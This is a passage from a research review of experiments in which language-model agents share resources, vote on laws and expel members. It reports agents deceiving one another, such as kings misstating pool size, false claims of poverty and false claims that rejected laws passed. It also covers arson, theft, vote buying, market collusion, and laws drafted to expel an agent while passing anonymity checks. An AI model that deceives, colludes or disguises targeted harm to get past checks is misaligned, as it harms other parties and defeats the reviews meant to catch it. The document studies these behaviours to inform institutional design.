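The strategy failed with human players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and 57.2 percent of players preferred the original learned rule. The ability to withhold coins, rather than the anonymity of the rule, protected the rich player. An AI agent whose operator fixes its contribution would not have that protection.

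Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training a rule to win votes can favor a majority over a minority. They suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities, much as constitutions do. They consider the danger less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players were the majority.

### Privileged positions in a shared commons

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes SovSim, an experiment that gives one agent a privilege from the start and measures what happens to a resource that four agents share. The agents do not vote. The experiment adapts a laboratory game that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people in 2011.

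The pool starts at $120. Each of the four agents may take up to $30 a round, in multiples of $3, and whatever remains doubles, up to a maximum of $120. The agents can therefore take $60 in total, or $15 each, without shrinking a full pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. Otherwise the game lasts 12 rounds. A dollar taken is worth a third of a point to the agent that takes it, while a dollar left in the pool is worth a quarter of a point to each of the four. An agent that takes an extra dollar therefore gains a twelfth of a point in that round, and each of the others loses a quarter of a point.

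Borah tested 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. All four agents in a game ran on the same model, and each model played every condition five times. Each model's totals are below.

| Condition | Position of the fourth agent | Games that lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Moves at the same time as the others, with the same $30 limit | 52 of 55 |
| Boss | Moves last and sees what the others took, with the same $30 limit | 36 of 55 |
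| King | Moves last and may take everything left | 15 of 55 |
| King with announcements | Same as king, and may also misstate the size of the pool | 7 of 55 |

Under equal rules, 10 of the 11 models sustained the pool in every game. With a king, only GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash did so, and seven models failed in every game. Borah used settings that remove most of the randomness from a model's answers, and some models behaved almost identically in all five games. The 55 games in each row are therefore not independent tests, and the pattern across the 11 models is better evidence than the number of games.

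Comparing the boss with the king isolates the effect of exempting one agent from a common limit. Borah paired the two conditions for six models, which gave 30 comparisons. The pool lasted longer under the boss in 22 of them, equally long in seven and shorter in one. It lasted 8.2 rounds on average under the boss and 4.5 under the king. But a common limit did not put the agents in equal positions. The same six models had averaged about 11.5 rounds when everyone moved at once, so letting one agent move last made the pool run out considerably sooner even when that agent had to obey the limit.

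An unequal arrangement can be stable. As boss, GPT-5 took about $30 a round while its workers took about $9 each, and the pool survived every game. By the payoff formula, the boss earned about 25.75 points a round and each worker about 18.75. If all four had taken $15, each would have earned 20.

When GPT-5 played the king, the pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average. The king took roughly 37 percent of what the others left, about the same share as the boss had taken, but the subordinates exceeded their sustainable share 64 percent of the time, up from 8 percent under the boss. Borah reports that many of them reasoned that restraint was pointless when the king could take everything anyway. The exemption did harm here even though the king made little use of it, because it gave the subordinates a reason to stop cooperating.

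Restraint also depended on the game continuing. GPT-4o's king typically took around $15 a round until the eleventh and then about $75 in the last, noting that the pool had no future rounds in which to regenerate. Similarly, in Weingast's model, people have no reason to defend one another if they will never meet again.

The words "king" and "peasant" might have prompted the models to play familiar roles. To check this, Borah renamed the roles "Agent D" and "Agent A". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which had behaved very differently from each other, each behaved much as before. Kings who could make announcements often lied, misstating the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds across six models, usually by understating it. This did not make the pool collapse detectably sooner, but it made payoffs less equal.

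SovSim measures the damage that a privilege does once it exists. The agents cannot vote to create or abolish the boss, and the same agent always moves last. Rotating the last move among all four agents would be a more general rule, but none of the four conditions includes it.

### Telling agents who will bear the loss

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, comes closest to testing the wording of a rule. Three agents hold 12 units between them and must contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule decides who is eliminated. In 33,924 games with seven models, Chen kept the agents and the task the same and changed only that rule. The figures below are the average share of agents eliminated.

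| Rule when the group falls short | gemini-3-pro | gpt-5.1 | Five smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent at random each round | 16% | 40% | 9–21% |
| One agent chosen by vote each round | 18% | 76% | 8–47% |
| The poorest agent each round | 48% | 71% | 15–46% |
| The richest agent each round | 9% | 37% | 22–58% |

The rule against the poorest agent resembles the lowest-balance rule for the five agents A to E. It is anonymous, but it gives the others a reason to sacrifice one member. If three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10 in total, the two richer ones can reach the target without the third. They can also contribute nothing, let the rule eliminate the agent with 1 unit, and reach the target afterwards. One agent reasoned that contributing nothing would keep agent A the poorest and get it eliminated. Under this rule,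 the poorest agent was eliminated in 30 to 87 percent of games, depending on the model.

Only the first rule in the table affects all agents equally, since they either all survive or are all eliminated. It was the safest rule for six of the seven models. For gemini-3-pro, however, it was the second most dangerous, and the rule against the richest agent was the safest. Chen explains failures under the equal rule by arguing that an agent that holds back loses nothing until the final round, so all three may wait for the others to contribute. An equal rule removes the incentive to pick a victim, but it also removes any individual penalty for failing to help.

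gpt-5.1 did worst under the voting rule. Chen expected agents under this rule to hold back their contributions as bargaining power and vote somebody out, which also means the group loses access to that agent's units. Models differ in this, though. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote laws that would remove members, then voted those laws down.

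Chen also tested what happens when agents do not know whom a rule targets. For gpt-5.1, the rule text either stated that the poorest agent would be eliminated or left this out, while the payoffs stayed the same. In single-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated 81 percent of the time when the text identified it as the target and 22 percent when it did not. Chen calls the second version anonymized, but the underlying rule still singled out the poorest agent, so it was not anonymous in the formal sense. It works more like a partial veil of ignorance, which hides the target from those who might exploit it. In repeated games the protection faded as the agents saw who was eliminated and worked out the hidden rule.

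## The GovSim-SelfGovern experiment

In Chen's games, the experimenter wrote the rules and the agents could only react to them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* describes GovSim-SelfGovern, an experiment in which Gregory Rehm, a researcher at Meta, had agents write their own rules. Five agents share a fishery, propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can permanently expel a member. The experiment allows targeted laws, so it cannot show whether a generality constraint works, but it does show how agents vote on laws that harm one of them, both when the ballot identifies the victim and when it doesn't.

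### The lake, the laws and the vote

The fishery comes from GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). A game lasts up to 12 rounds. Agents catch fish from a lake, and the fish they leave double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. If Sₜ is the stock at the start of round t, rᵢₜ is agent i's catch and Cₜ₊₁ is the capacity in the next round, then

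Sₜ₊₁ = min(Cₜ₊₁, 2 · max[0, Sₜ − Σᵢ rᵢₜ]).

Say the lake is at its capacity of 100 units of fish. If the agents catch 35, the remaining 65 would double to 130, but the capacity limits the stock to 100. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 double to only 80.

Each agent needs 7 units a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if these don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game permanently. Rehm set three levels of scarcity.

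| Condition | Lake capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 at the end | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 at the end | 35 |

Under duress, all five agents can survive if they save enough of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, the harvest cannot feed all five for the whole game, and by the end it supports exactly four.

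After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law as a function in the programming language Python. A law can read an agent's name, last catch, total catch and number of rounds in the game. It can change catch limits, penalties, savings, the common treasury, and the field that records whether an agent is still a member. A sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the game, runs each proposal on the current state. If a law breaks a rule, the agent that proposed it gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it. The sandbox rejects laws that create fish out of nothing, set a catch limit too low to live on, or remove every agent, but it accepts laws that expel a particular agent by name.

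Voters see a one-sentence summary of each law and a list of its immediate effects, such as an agent called Kate leaving the game, but they don't see the code. A law that wins a majority takes effect and runs again every round until the group repeals it.

Rehm used eight models, two from each of four developers: Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini), Alibaba (Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash) and Mistral (Large 3 and Small 4). Rehm ran each model five times in every condition, for 40 runs per condition. All five agents in a run used the same model.

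The main measure is *intact-community survival*, which equals 1 if the game lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves, and 0 otherwise. Expelled members do not count as starved, so a group that expels four agents and feeds the fifth for 12 rounds scores 1. A faction could therefore expel its rivals and still get a perfect score, so the survival figures don't measure capture.

### What the groups passed and rejected

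Under abundance, 75.0 percent of groups survived intact when they could make laws and 52.5 percent when they could not. Each group with laws was paired with a group without them that used the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the group with laws survived intact, and in three pairs only the group without laws did (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the p-value to .211, so the benefit is uncertain. Under duress, 5 percent of groups survived intact with or without laws. Under fatal scarcity, 2.5 percent survived intact with laws and none did without them.

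The agents proposed laws that could have saved more of these groups but voted them down. The 2,171 proposals from the standard games with laws are grouped by type below, except for a few that fit none of the types.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
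| Removal, with no victim in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |

A preview shows no victim when the removal depends on a condition that the current state doesn't meet, such as a very low stock.

The agents used the power to expel less readily than Buchanan and Congleton's majority would have. Under abundance, when the lake could feed everybody, 117 of 852 proposals could remove a member, and the groups passed three of them. Under fatal scarcity, the groups voted on 118 bills that named victims. Of these, 91 would have expelled two or more agents at once, and only one of the 91 passed. Agents facing removal voted yes 6 percent of the time, and those who would have stayed voted yes only 18 percent of the time. Expelling two agents leaves three who benefit, enough for a majority, so the low support among those who would have stayed suggests they were reluctant. However, these agents had no organized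 faction to serve. They ran on the same model, needed the same amount of fish and had no private goals that set them against one another.

Two changes made survival under fatal scarcity more common. Extended reasoning before proposals and votes raised the intact survival rate to 27.5 percent, and all eleven successful groups had expelled members. Starting the game with 100 units in the treasury also raised the rate to 27.5 percent, but ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five agents by sharing out the reserve. The treasury cut removal bills from 23 percent of proposals to 6 percent. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote led to a 15 percent intact survival rate, which did not differ significantly from the rate in the standard games.

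A ban on naming agents would hardly have affected these bills. Across all the games with laws, 689 of the 701 removal bills named nobody in the code. They identified the agents to remove by description, and some of the descriptions worked like names. A Qwen 3.5 Flash agent wrote a law that calculated how many agents the lake could feed and expelled everyone past that number on the list. If the order of the list never changes, "the fifth agent on the list" always means the same agent.

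The one large expulsion that passed has a similar flaw. A comment in its code describes a "fair lottery", but the code ranks agents by their time in the game and keeps those with the least. All five agents start together, so they tied unless one had spent time outside the group. Python leaves tied items in their original order, so list position would have determined the survivor. The law passed three to two and expelled four agents, including its author. Three of those four had voted for it. The remaining agent lasted to the end, so the run counts as intact survival.

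Authors who write impersonal laws often learn from the preview whom their law will affect. In the standard and treasury games under fatal scarcity, authors voted for their own removal bills 66.1 percent of the time when the preview named only others, and 18.9 percent of the time when it named them. For Qwen 3.5 122B, the figures were 85 and 3 percent. An author could support a principle while drafting it, then oppose it after the preview showed that it applied to them. Rawls's veil of ignorance is meant to prevent something close to this.

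### Naming the victim and delaying the harm

Bills that show no victim might pass more often because they are better laws. To rule this out, Rehm took a law that a Mistral Small 4 agent had written as an emergency measure in a recorded game and changed only a few details. When the stock falls to a set threshold, the law cuts every catch limit to the minimum and suspends any agent whose last catch and savings total less than 7. In the test ballots, one agent had caught 5 and the others 7, so the law would suspend only that agent.

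When the threshold was above the current stock, the removal took effect immediately and the preview showed who would be expelled. When the threshold was 10, below the current stock, the removal would take effect only in a future crisis, and the preview showed no effects. Rehm paired each version with a harmless one that raised the low-catching agent's limit instead of expelling it. The eight models voted in separate calls, outside any game, and cast 2,382 usable ballots.

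Approval of the removal was 8.3 percent when the preview named the victim and 54.7 percent when the removal was deferred. The harmless versions got 60.1 and 63.0 percent, respectively. Expelling an agent lowered the law's approval by about 52 points in the first case and about 8 in the second. Under fatal scarcity, the deferred removal got slightly higher approval than its harmless version.

The one-sentence summary mentioned the removal, and two thirds of voters on the deferred version described it in their written reasons, so inattention alone does not explain the result. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full source code, 80 percent described the removal. Approval dropped to 35.4 percent for the deferred removal and 4.2 percent for the immediate one, so the gap remained.

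This comparison changes two things, because the deferred version both delays the removal and leaves out the victim's name. Rehm tested the two changes separately in a second round of ballots. One new version expelled an agent immediately, but its preview gave only a count ("1 agent: REMOVED"). Another deferred the removal but added a line stating whom the law would expel in a crisis. The table shows approval overall and by whether the victim was another agent or the voter.

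| Version of the removal | All ballots | Victim is another agent | Victim is the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, victim named | 9.3% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Immediate, count only | 15.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Deferred, victim named | 33.0% | 50.6% | 15.3% |
| Deferred, nobody named | 55.0% | 56.1% | 53.8% |

Timing affected approval more than naming did. Deferring an unnamed removal raised approval by 40 points, while taking the name off an immediate removal raised it by about 6. That increase came from just two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B.

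But deferral also made the harm uncertain. If the stock never falls to 10, nobody is expelled, and if it does fall, a different agent might by then be the one short of fish. Some voters may have approved because they thought the removal unlikely. The deferred version also comes closer to Hayek's idea of law, a standing rule about circumstances that nobody can yet foresee, whereas the immediate version is in effect a decision about one known agent. So Hayek might have regarded part of the higher approval as reasonable. Rehm's data can't separate the effect of delay from that of uncertainty, because no version expelled an agent at a fixed later date.

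### What hiding identities changes

When ballots did not name the victim, agents judged their own removal much as they judged anyone else's. In the first round of ballots, when the preview named the victim, approval of the voter's own removal was 10.7 points lower than approval of a peer's. When the removal was deferred and the victim unnamed, approval of the voter's own removal was 0.6 points higher. When an added line named the future victim, it was 37.3 points lower. Even the unnamed ballots listed every agent's catch, so a careful voter could have worked out who was at risk, but most evidently did not do so or did not act on it.

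The bias that disappeared when identities were hidden was the victim's resistance to its own removal. Naming the victim of a deferred law cut approval by 39 points among victims and by 6 among everyone else. If one of five agents is the victim and all five vote at the average rates, a deferred removal gets about 2.8 yes votes when the victim is unnamed and about 2.2 when it is named, with three needed to pass. These averages combine models that vote very differently, so they don't predict how any particular group would vote. But a group that hides identities to make its votes impartial could help a harmful law pass, because the victim would be less likely to oppose it.

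Factions could also exploit the delay. A, B and C could make D's removal depend on a condition that looks like prudent emergency planning, and D might vote for it. They could then bring the condition about, perhaps by overfishing until the stock falls below the threshold, although this would leave them with a depleted lake. In one of Rehm's games with extended reasoning, a law passed unanimously after a preview in which all five agents remained members. Two rounds later, four of them were no longer members. Nobody appears to have planned this, but a faction could do the same on purpose.

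Hiding group labels has a clearer benefit. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into two games. In one, the agents elected a leader. In the other, they voted each round on which peer to remove until only a small group was left. Every agent had the same goal, and none gained by favoring its own family. When the prompts displayed each agent's family, agents from the same family mostly agreed with one another and the group split into camps. This happened in all 24 experiments with labels and in none of the 12 without them.

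When the researchers shuffled the labels, agents still sided with others that carried the same false label. Arbitrary colors also produced camps. Leader elections took about 40 percent more rounds when agents had labels. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that the operator keep the labels for its own records but hide them from agents. These camps are milder than factions in the sense used here, because nobody profited at anyone else's expense.

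Agents can sometimes infer hidden information from events, as they did in Chen's repeated games. In those games, gpt-5.1 eliminated the poorest agent 65 percent of the time even when the text did not identify the target, compared with 87 percent when it did. Hiding the target also did harm under the rule that eliminates the richest agent, raising the average share of agents eliminated by 29 percentage points, because a rich agent that didn't know it was at risk had less reason to cover the shortfall itself.

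An operator could withhold model families, which are irrelevant to most laws, and still show voters how many members a law would expel and under what conditions. Rehm tested a count for immediate removals, and it kept approval at 15 percent. Nobody knows whether a count would work as well for deferred removals.

### Requiring a reason to expel someone

In another set of ballots, 5,760 in all, the models voted on a blunter law that permanently expels one named agent. Rehm kept the law the same and put different notes at the top of the prompt. With no note, the models approved a peer's removal 50.0 percent of the time and their own 15.0 percent.

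One note introduced a due-process rule that allowed removal only after a documented violation by the affected agent, with public evidence and an earlier warning. The bill met none of these conditions. Approval of a peer's removal fell by about 28 points, to 22.5 percent, with drops of 7 to 57 points across all eight models. The effect was 14.6 points in a separate estimate that averages peers' and voters' own removals and excludes ballots with extended reasoning. Approval of a peer's removal fell by only 10 points when voters were told that the expelled agent would not survive.

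Even so, the models approved a peer's removal on more than a fifth of ballots, although the note had just forbidden it. The note was only text in a prompt, and the law would have run regardless. It had even less effect under fatal scarcity, when seven models approved the removal on 30 of 70 ballots despite the note, counting votes on peers and on themselves together. With extended reasoning they approved it on 18 of 70, while approval without any note rose from 34 ballots to 53. Reasoning seems to have made the models both readier to expel an agent and more attentive to a rule against it, though the drop from 30 to 18 is uncertain because the models differed widely.

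Another note, closer to the motive behind a faction, told each voter to put its own survival above any claim about the greater good. Approval of a peer's removal rose to 62.9 percent, and approval of the voter's own removal fell to 0.8 percent. Under fatal scarcity, a note praising sacrifice for the community raised approval of the voter's own removal to 91 percent. These effects are so large that the reluctance to expel that Rehm found in the ordinary games may not persist under different instructions.

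Unlike generality, due process permits action against a particular member who has broken a rule, and some groups need that power. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, another fishing experiment with language-model agents, one greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds despite social pressure. When a majority could vote to return the offender's catch to the lake, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Because such a vote singles out one agent, a generality constraint would have to allow it as enforcement of an earlier general rule, such as a catch limit, while still forbidding the group from penalizing an agent that had broken no rule.

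### A permutation test for laws written as code

Because these laws are programs, a sandbox can test them for anonymity by swapping two agents' circumstances and checking whether their outcomes also swap. In the following example, which is not from Rehm's study, each law expels every agent `a` that meets its condition.

| Law | Condition |
|---|---|
| Named agent | `a.name == "D"` |
| Poorest agent | `a.account == min(b.account for b in world.agents if b.active)` |
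| Catch limit | `a.last_catch > 10` |

Suppose agents A to E have savings of 12, 9, 8, 2 and 6, and their last catches were 8, 7, 9, 12 and 7. All three laws expel D, and Rehm's preview would look the same for each. If A and D swap numbers while the names and the order of the list stay the same, A has savings of 2 and a last catch of 12, so an anonymous law should expel A instead of D.

| Law | Expelled at first | Expelled after the exchange | Result |
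|---|---|---|---|
| Named agent | D | D | Fails |
| Poorest agent | D | A | Passes |
| Catch limit | D | A | Passes |

A full test of this state would try all 120 ways of distributing the five sets of numbers. The names and list positions have to stay fixed. If the tester moved D's whole record, name included, the first law would still apply to D in its new position and would pass the test. Keeping positions fixed also catches laws like the one that expelled agents from the end of the list.

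A test that uses only the current state is easy to fool. Suppose the lake holds 80 units and the condition is `world.stock < 30 and a.name == "D"`. The law expels nobody in any of the 120 arrangements, so it passes. If the tester lowers the stock to 25, the law expels D in every arrangement and fails. Rehm's voters missed deferred removals in much the same way, because the preview covered only the present. Testing several stock levels in the sandbox could also show voters that the law would expel someone in a crisis.

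Permutation tests cannot detect a law that singles out D by its exact balance. A fourth law, which expels any agent with savings of exactly 2, passes them in every state. Changing the agents' numbers one at a time reveals more.

| Starting state | Named agent | Poorest agent | Catch limit | Savings of exactly 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | D | D | D | D |
| D catches 7 | D | D | nobody | D |
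| D's savings are 3 | D | D | D | nobody |
| D's savings are 7 | D | E | D | nobody |
| A catches 13 | D | D | A and D | D |

The fourth law is clearly aimed at D, because D would be exempt with one unit more or one unit less in savings. No sensible policy on poverty works like that. The catch limit looks more like a real rule of conduct, since D can avoid breaking it by fishing less and A can break it too.

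The law against the poorest agent is harder to judge. D can escape only if another agent becomes the poorest. But since enacted laws run every round, this one would expel a second agent at the start of the next round, before the group could vote to repeal it. A majority that only wanted to get rid of D would have to limit the law to a single round. The tester would detect that limit by changing the round number, and it would be a good reason for suspicion.

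Software engineers already use tests of this kind. *Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced Themis, a tool that generates inputs for a program and measures whether it discriminates. Its developers found that discrimination was common even in software designed to be fair. A later survey with the same main title, *Fairness Testing* (2022), explains the underlying criterion that changing a sensitive attribute, such as a person's race, should not change the result. For an AI collective, the sensitive attributes would be an agent's name and its place in the list. The survey also describes tools that search for discriminatory cases instead of sampling at random, which would help find a condition that a drafter had hidden in an unlikely state.

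Sometimes the law requires an attribute to matter. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) deals with programs that prepare American tax returns, for which testers rarely know the correct result in advance. They can instead check that a blind taxpayer owes less than an otherwise identical taxpayer who is not blind, because the law grants the blind taxpayer a larger deduction. Running more permutations would not show which differences should count, so someone has to decide that beforehand. Buchanan found the same decision hard when he considered aid to blind people.

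No finite set of tests covers every state, so an operator might prefer to hide agents' identities from the laws. It could remove names from the interface and shuffle the list before each run. The outcomes of laws that depend on list position would then depend on chance, and the law whose comment described a "fair lottery" would have been one if the agents were tied. Drafters could still identify agents from other data. An agent's total catch to several decimal places is probably unique, so a law that mentions that figure could single out the agent while remaining anonymous in form.

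### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared groups of AI agents that are allowed to pass targeted laws with matched groups that are not. Rehm's agents make laws without that limit, Chen's can neither make rules nor form coalitions, and Del Giudice and colleagues vary only what agents know about one another.

Even detailed plans for AI constitutions can omit the idea of general and impersonal rules. *AgentCity* (2026), by Anbang Ruan and Xing Zhang, describes an economy of agents with separate branches of government and basic rules that only humans can write. An automatic review checks whether each proposal fits budget limits, the agents' capabilities and the separation of powers, and whether the dependencies between tasks are consistent. It does not check whether the proposal singles anyone out. Rehm says that Ruan and Zhang have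 not yet reported a completed evaluation of the system.

The original GovSim experiments offer an indirect hint, since agents managed the shared resource significantly better when they used "universalization", which means asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Universalization resembles the Kantian test that Gray found in Hayek, but it guided how agents reasoned about their own behavior and did not restrict what a majority could do to the others.

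*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a research program that places matched populations of agents under different institutions. A study of generality could reuse much of GovSim-SelfGovern, since the generality constraint would be one more check in the sandbox. One set of groups could pass any law, a second could pass only laws that name no agent, and a third could pass only laws that satisfy the permutation test in many states. The first two sets would probably differ little, because 98 percent of Rehm's removal bills already named no agent.

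The experiment would also need a faction. Three of the five agents could share a private goal that the other two don't have, and the lake could hold enough fish for everybody, so that nobody could justify an expulsion as a necessary sacrifice. Some games should include a greedy outsider, to check whether the constraint prevents the group from defending itself. The researchers would have to record what each agent lost, because a game with a successful purge would still count as a success if they measured only intact survival.

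## Agent societies under one constitution

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten language-model agents live, work, publish and vote. Researchers at the company Emergence AI ran five copies of the town for 15 days under the same rules, changing only the models behind the agents. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. All ten agents in each town were subject to the same laws (Fortune, 2026). No experiment has compared agent groups with and without a generality constraint.

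### One set of rules, five outcomes

Each agent starts with 3 credits and needs credits to recharge its energy. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Agents earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Each agent also has a role, such as explorer or resource strategist, with its own aims. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

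A proposal becomes law when 70 percent of all agents support it, counting its author. In a town of ten, any seven agents can impose a law on the other three, and any four can block a proposal. A successful proposal can amend the constitution, redistribute credits, or sanction or delete a particular agent. A language model called the Town Hall Administrator checks proposals for clarity and duplication and carries out those that pass. Akkil and colleagues describe no check on whom a proposal targets, so the agents can pass laws that treat them unequally, even though the constitution itself applies equally to all ten.

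A majority could also use two of the constitution's general articles against a quiet opponent, although neither article names anyone. Article 2 treats silence as a violation of civic duty. Article 3 permits silence but calls stagnation a breach of the social contract, and agents that fail to achieve their goals through "tangible outcomes" lose their influence over how the town allocates resources.

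The table takes its survival and voting figures from the paper and its crime counts from Emergence AI's own post, *Emergence World*. Crimes are completed punches, thefts and arsons.

| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favor | 12 |
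| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | Most votes of any town, about 55% in favor | 15 |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | 183 | Few proposals before the town died out | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | No votes | 0 |

The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected the actions they needed to survive, and all died within a week.

These figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and saw the same broad pattern, though the numbers varied. They make no statistical claims about the models. The crime counts are also inconsistent. For the mixed town, the post reports 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, while an appendix to the paper lists 56.

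Under the same rules, one town had no crimes and another had several hundred, so equal rules alone can't explain the peace in the Claude town. But the study can't show how much they helped, because it included no town with unequal rules or without rules.

The bans on crime were written down, but the software did not enforce them. The theft tool's description warned that stealing was a crime, yet an agent that called the tool still received up to 10 of its victim's credits. The victim and any bystanders would know who did it, but any further penalty was up to the agents. The software did enforce some other rules. For example, it blocked any attempt to vote outside the town hall, whatever the agent's reasons. Akkil and colleagues recommend enforcing more safety rules this way.

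### Near-unanimity in the Claude town

Emergence AI describes the 98 percent approval rate in the Claude town as a rubber stamp. The voting procedure may explain part of the rate, because a proposal passes automatically once it has six votes besides its author's, and agents who would have voted later may never vote. The agents cast 332 votes on the 58 proposals, and only about seven of those votes were against. If all nine agents other than the author had voted on each proposal, there would have been 522 votes.

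A permanent bloc of seven could have produced almost the same record. One member would propose a law, the other six would pass it, and the remaining three agents would never get to vote. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal is consistent with such a bloc, but also with ten agents who agreed about nearly everything. Telling the two apart would require knowing who voted with whom. *NomicLaw* (2025), an experiment in which language models propose laws and vote on one another's proposals, uses such voting patterns to measure trust and reciprocity.

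Some of the evidence counts against a predatory bloc. Nobody died in the Claude town, and its credits were the most evenly spread of the three towns with survivors. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one member holds everything, was 0.48. That is still a lot of inequality after two weeks, since everyone started with 3 credits. The mixed town's coefficient was 0.59 among three survivors. The usual formula cannot give more than 0.67 for three members, so one of them must have held about nine tenths of the credits.

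On their first day, the Claude agents passed twelve measures, including "Inaction Tax: Redistributing Credits from Stagnant Agents". Flora, one of the ten characters used in every town regardless of model, proposed the tax. Flora's role instructions called for an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. The title describes conduct instead of naming an agent, and in principle any agent can avoid the tax by acting. But who pays depends on what counts as inaction. If the test were the number of publications, the agent assigned to build traditions and look after the community might pay more than the agent assigned to publish experiments. All ten agents ran on the same model, but their roles gave them different interests. Akkil and colleagues do not report who paid.

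The town without crimes also had the most confirmed deception. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the credit records and found 18 false claims of poverty, such as an agent with credits left telling others that it had none and would shut down. Several were the same lie told to different agents. The ban on deception was as general as the ban on arson, but the software records fires and usually doesn't record lies. Agents that break rules in less visible ways are therefore less likely to face a penalty, even when the rules are the same for everyone.

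### Bought votes, false laws and removals

In the Grok town, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could verify only two vote purchases and no completed bribes. In one purchase, two Grok agents voted for each other's proposals. In the other, an agent in the mixed town received credits for its vote and then returned them. The threshold for passing a proposal may have discouraged buyers, because an author needed six other votes.

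Agents could also lie about what the law was. In the mixed town, Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" after the group had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after another proposal failed, a different agent claimed it had passed. The software also mistakenly marked a proposal to create a new resident as implemented, though the resident never appeared.

Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown for the mixed town. Flora twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, who then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. The rules prohibited arson, but nobody had stopped Flora, and Kade broke the same set of rules when it took revenge. The Claude agents in the all-Claude town committed no crimes.

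Grok agents changed in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Each town was run only once, which is not enough to establish this, particularly since the three Grok agents in the mixed town had only three of the ten roles.

Emergence AI reports that the agent Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal and, in its diary, called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". In GovSim-SelfGovern, by contrast, agents rarely approved their own removal when the ballot named them.

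Neither the paper nor the company's post quotes the measure, reported elsewhere as the "Agent Removal Act", or states whom it covered. A standing law to remove any agent after repeated arson would be a general rule that was then applied to Mira, while a resolution to delete Mira would be a targeted rule. The town's constitution allowed both. Emergence AI has released its records of proposals and votes, which should show which one the agents passed.

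The 70 percent threshold is a procedural check of the kind Young prefers to a ban on discrimination, but it protects members poorly if the majority can delete them. Suppose the threshold counts only living agents. Seven of ten can delete the other three. Five of the remaining seven can then delete two more, four of the remaining five can delete one, and three of the remaining four can delete another. That leaves three agents, who must all agree to do anything further. A core of three can end up controlling the whole town if it finds enough allies at each step, some of whom it deletes in the next.

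### A written ban and a ban with fines

The towns do not show whether agents would have obeyed the bans if breaking them had carried a reliable penalty. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell two products over many rounds. They cannot talk to each other, but each sees past prices, quantities, market shares and profits. They can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only one product and faces no competition.

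Both firms earn more if they divide the market. In the earlier study that this one replicates, product A costs firm 1 $40 a unit and firm 2 $50, and the costs are reversed for product B. Each product's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit sold. If the firms don't collude and each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, firm 1 makes about 47 units of A and 27 of B, and firm 2 does the reverse. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only the product it can make more cheaply, it produces 60 units, the price of both products rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800 a round.

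Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt contained a fixed notice that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It warned that decisions might be monitored, but no penalty followed. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion and imposed penalties according to published rules that applied to both firms and that neither could change.

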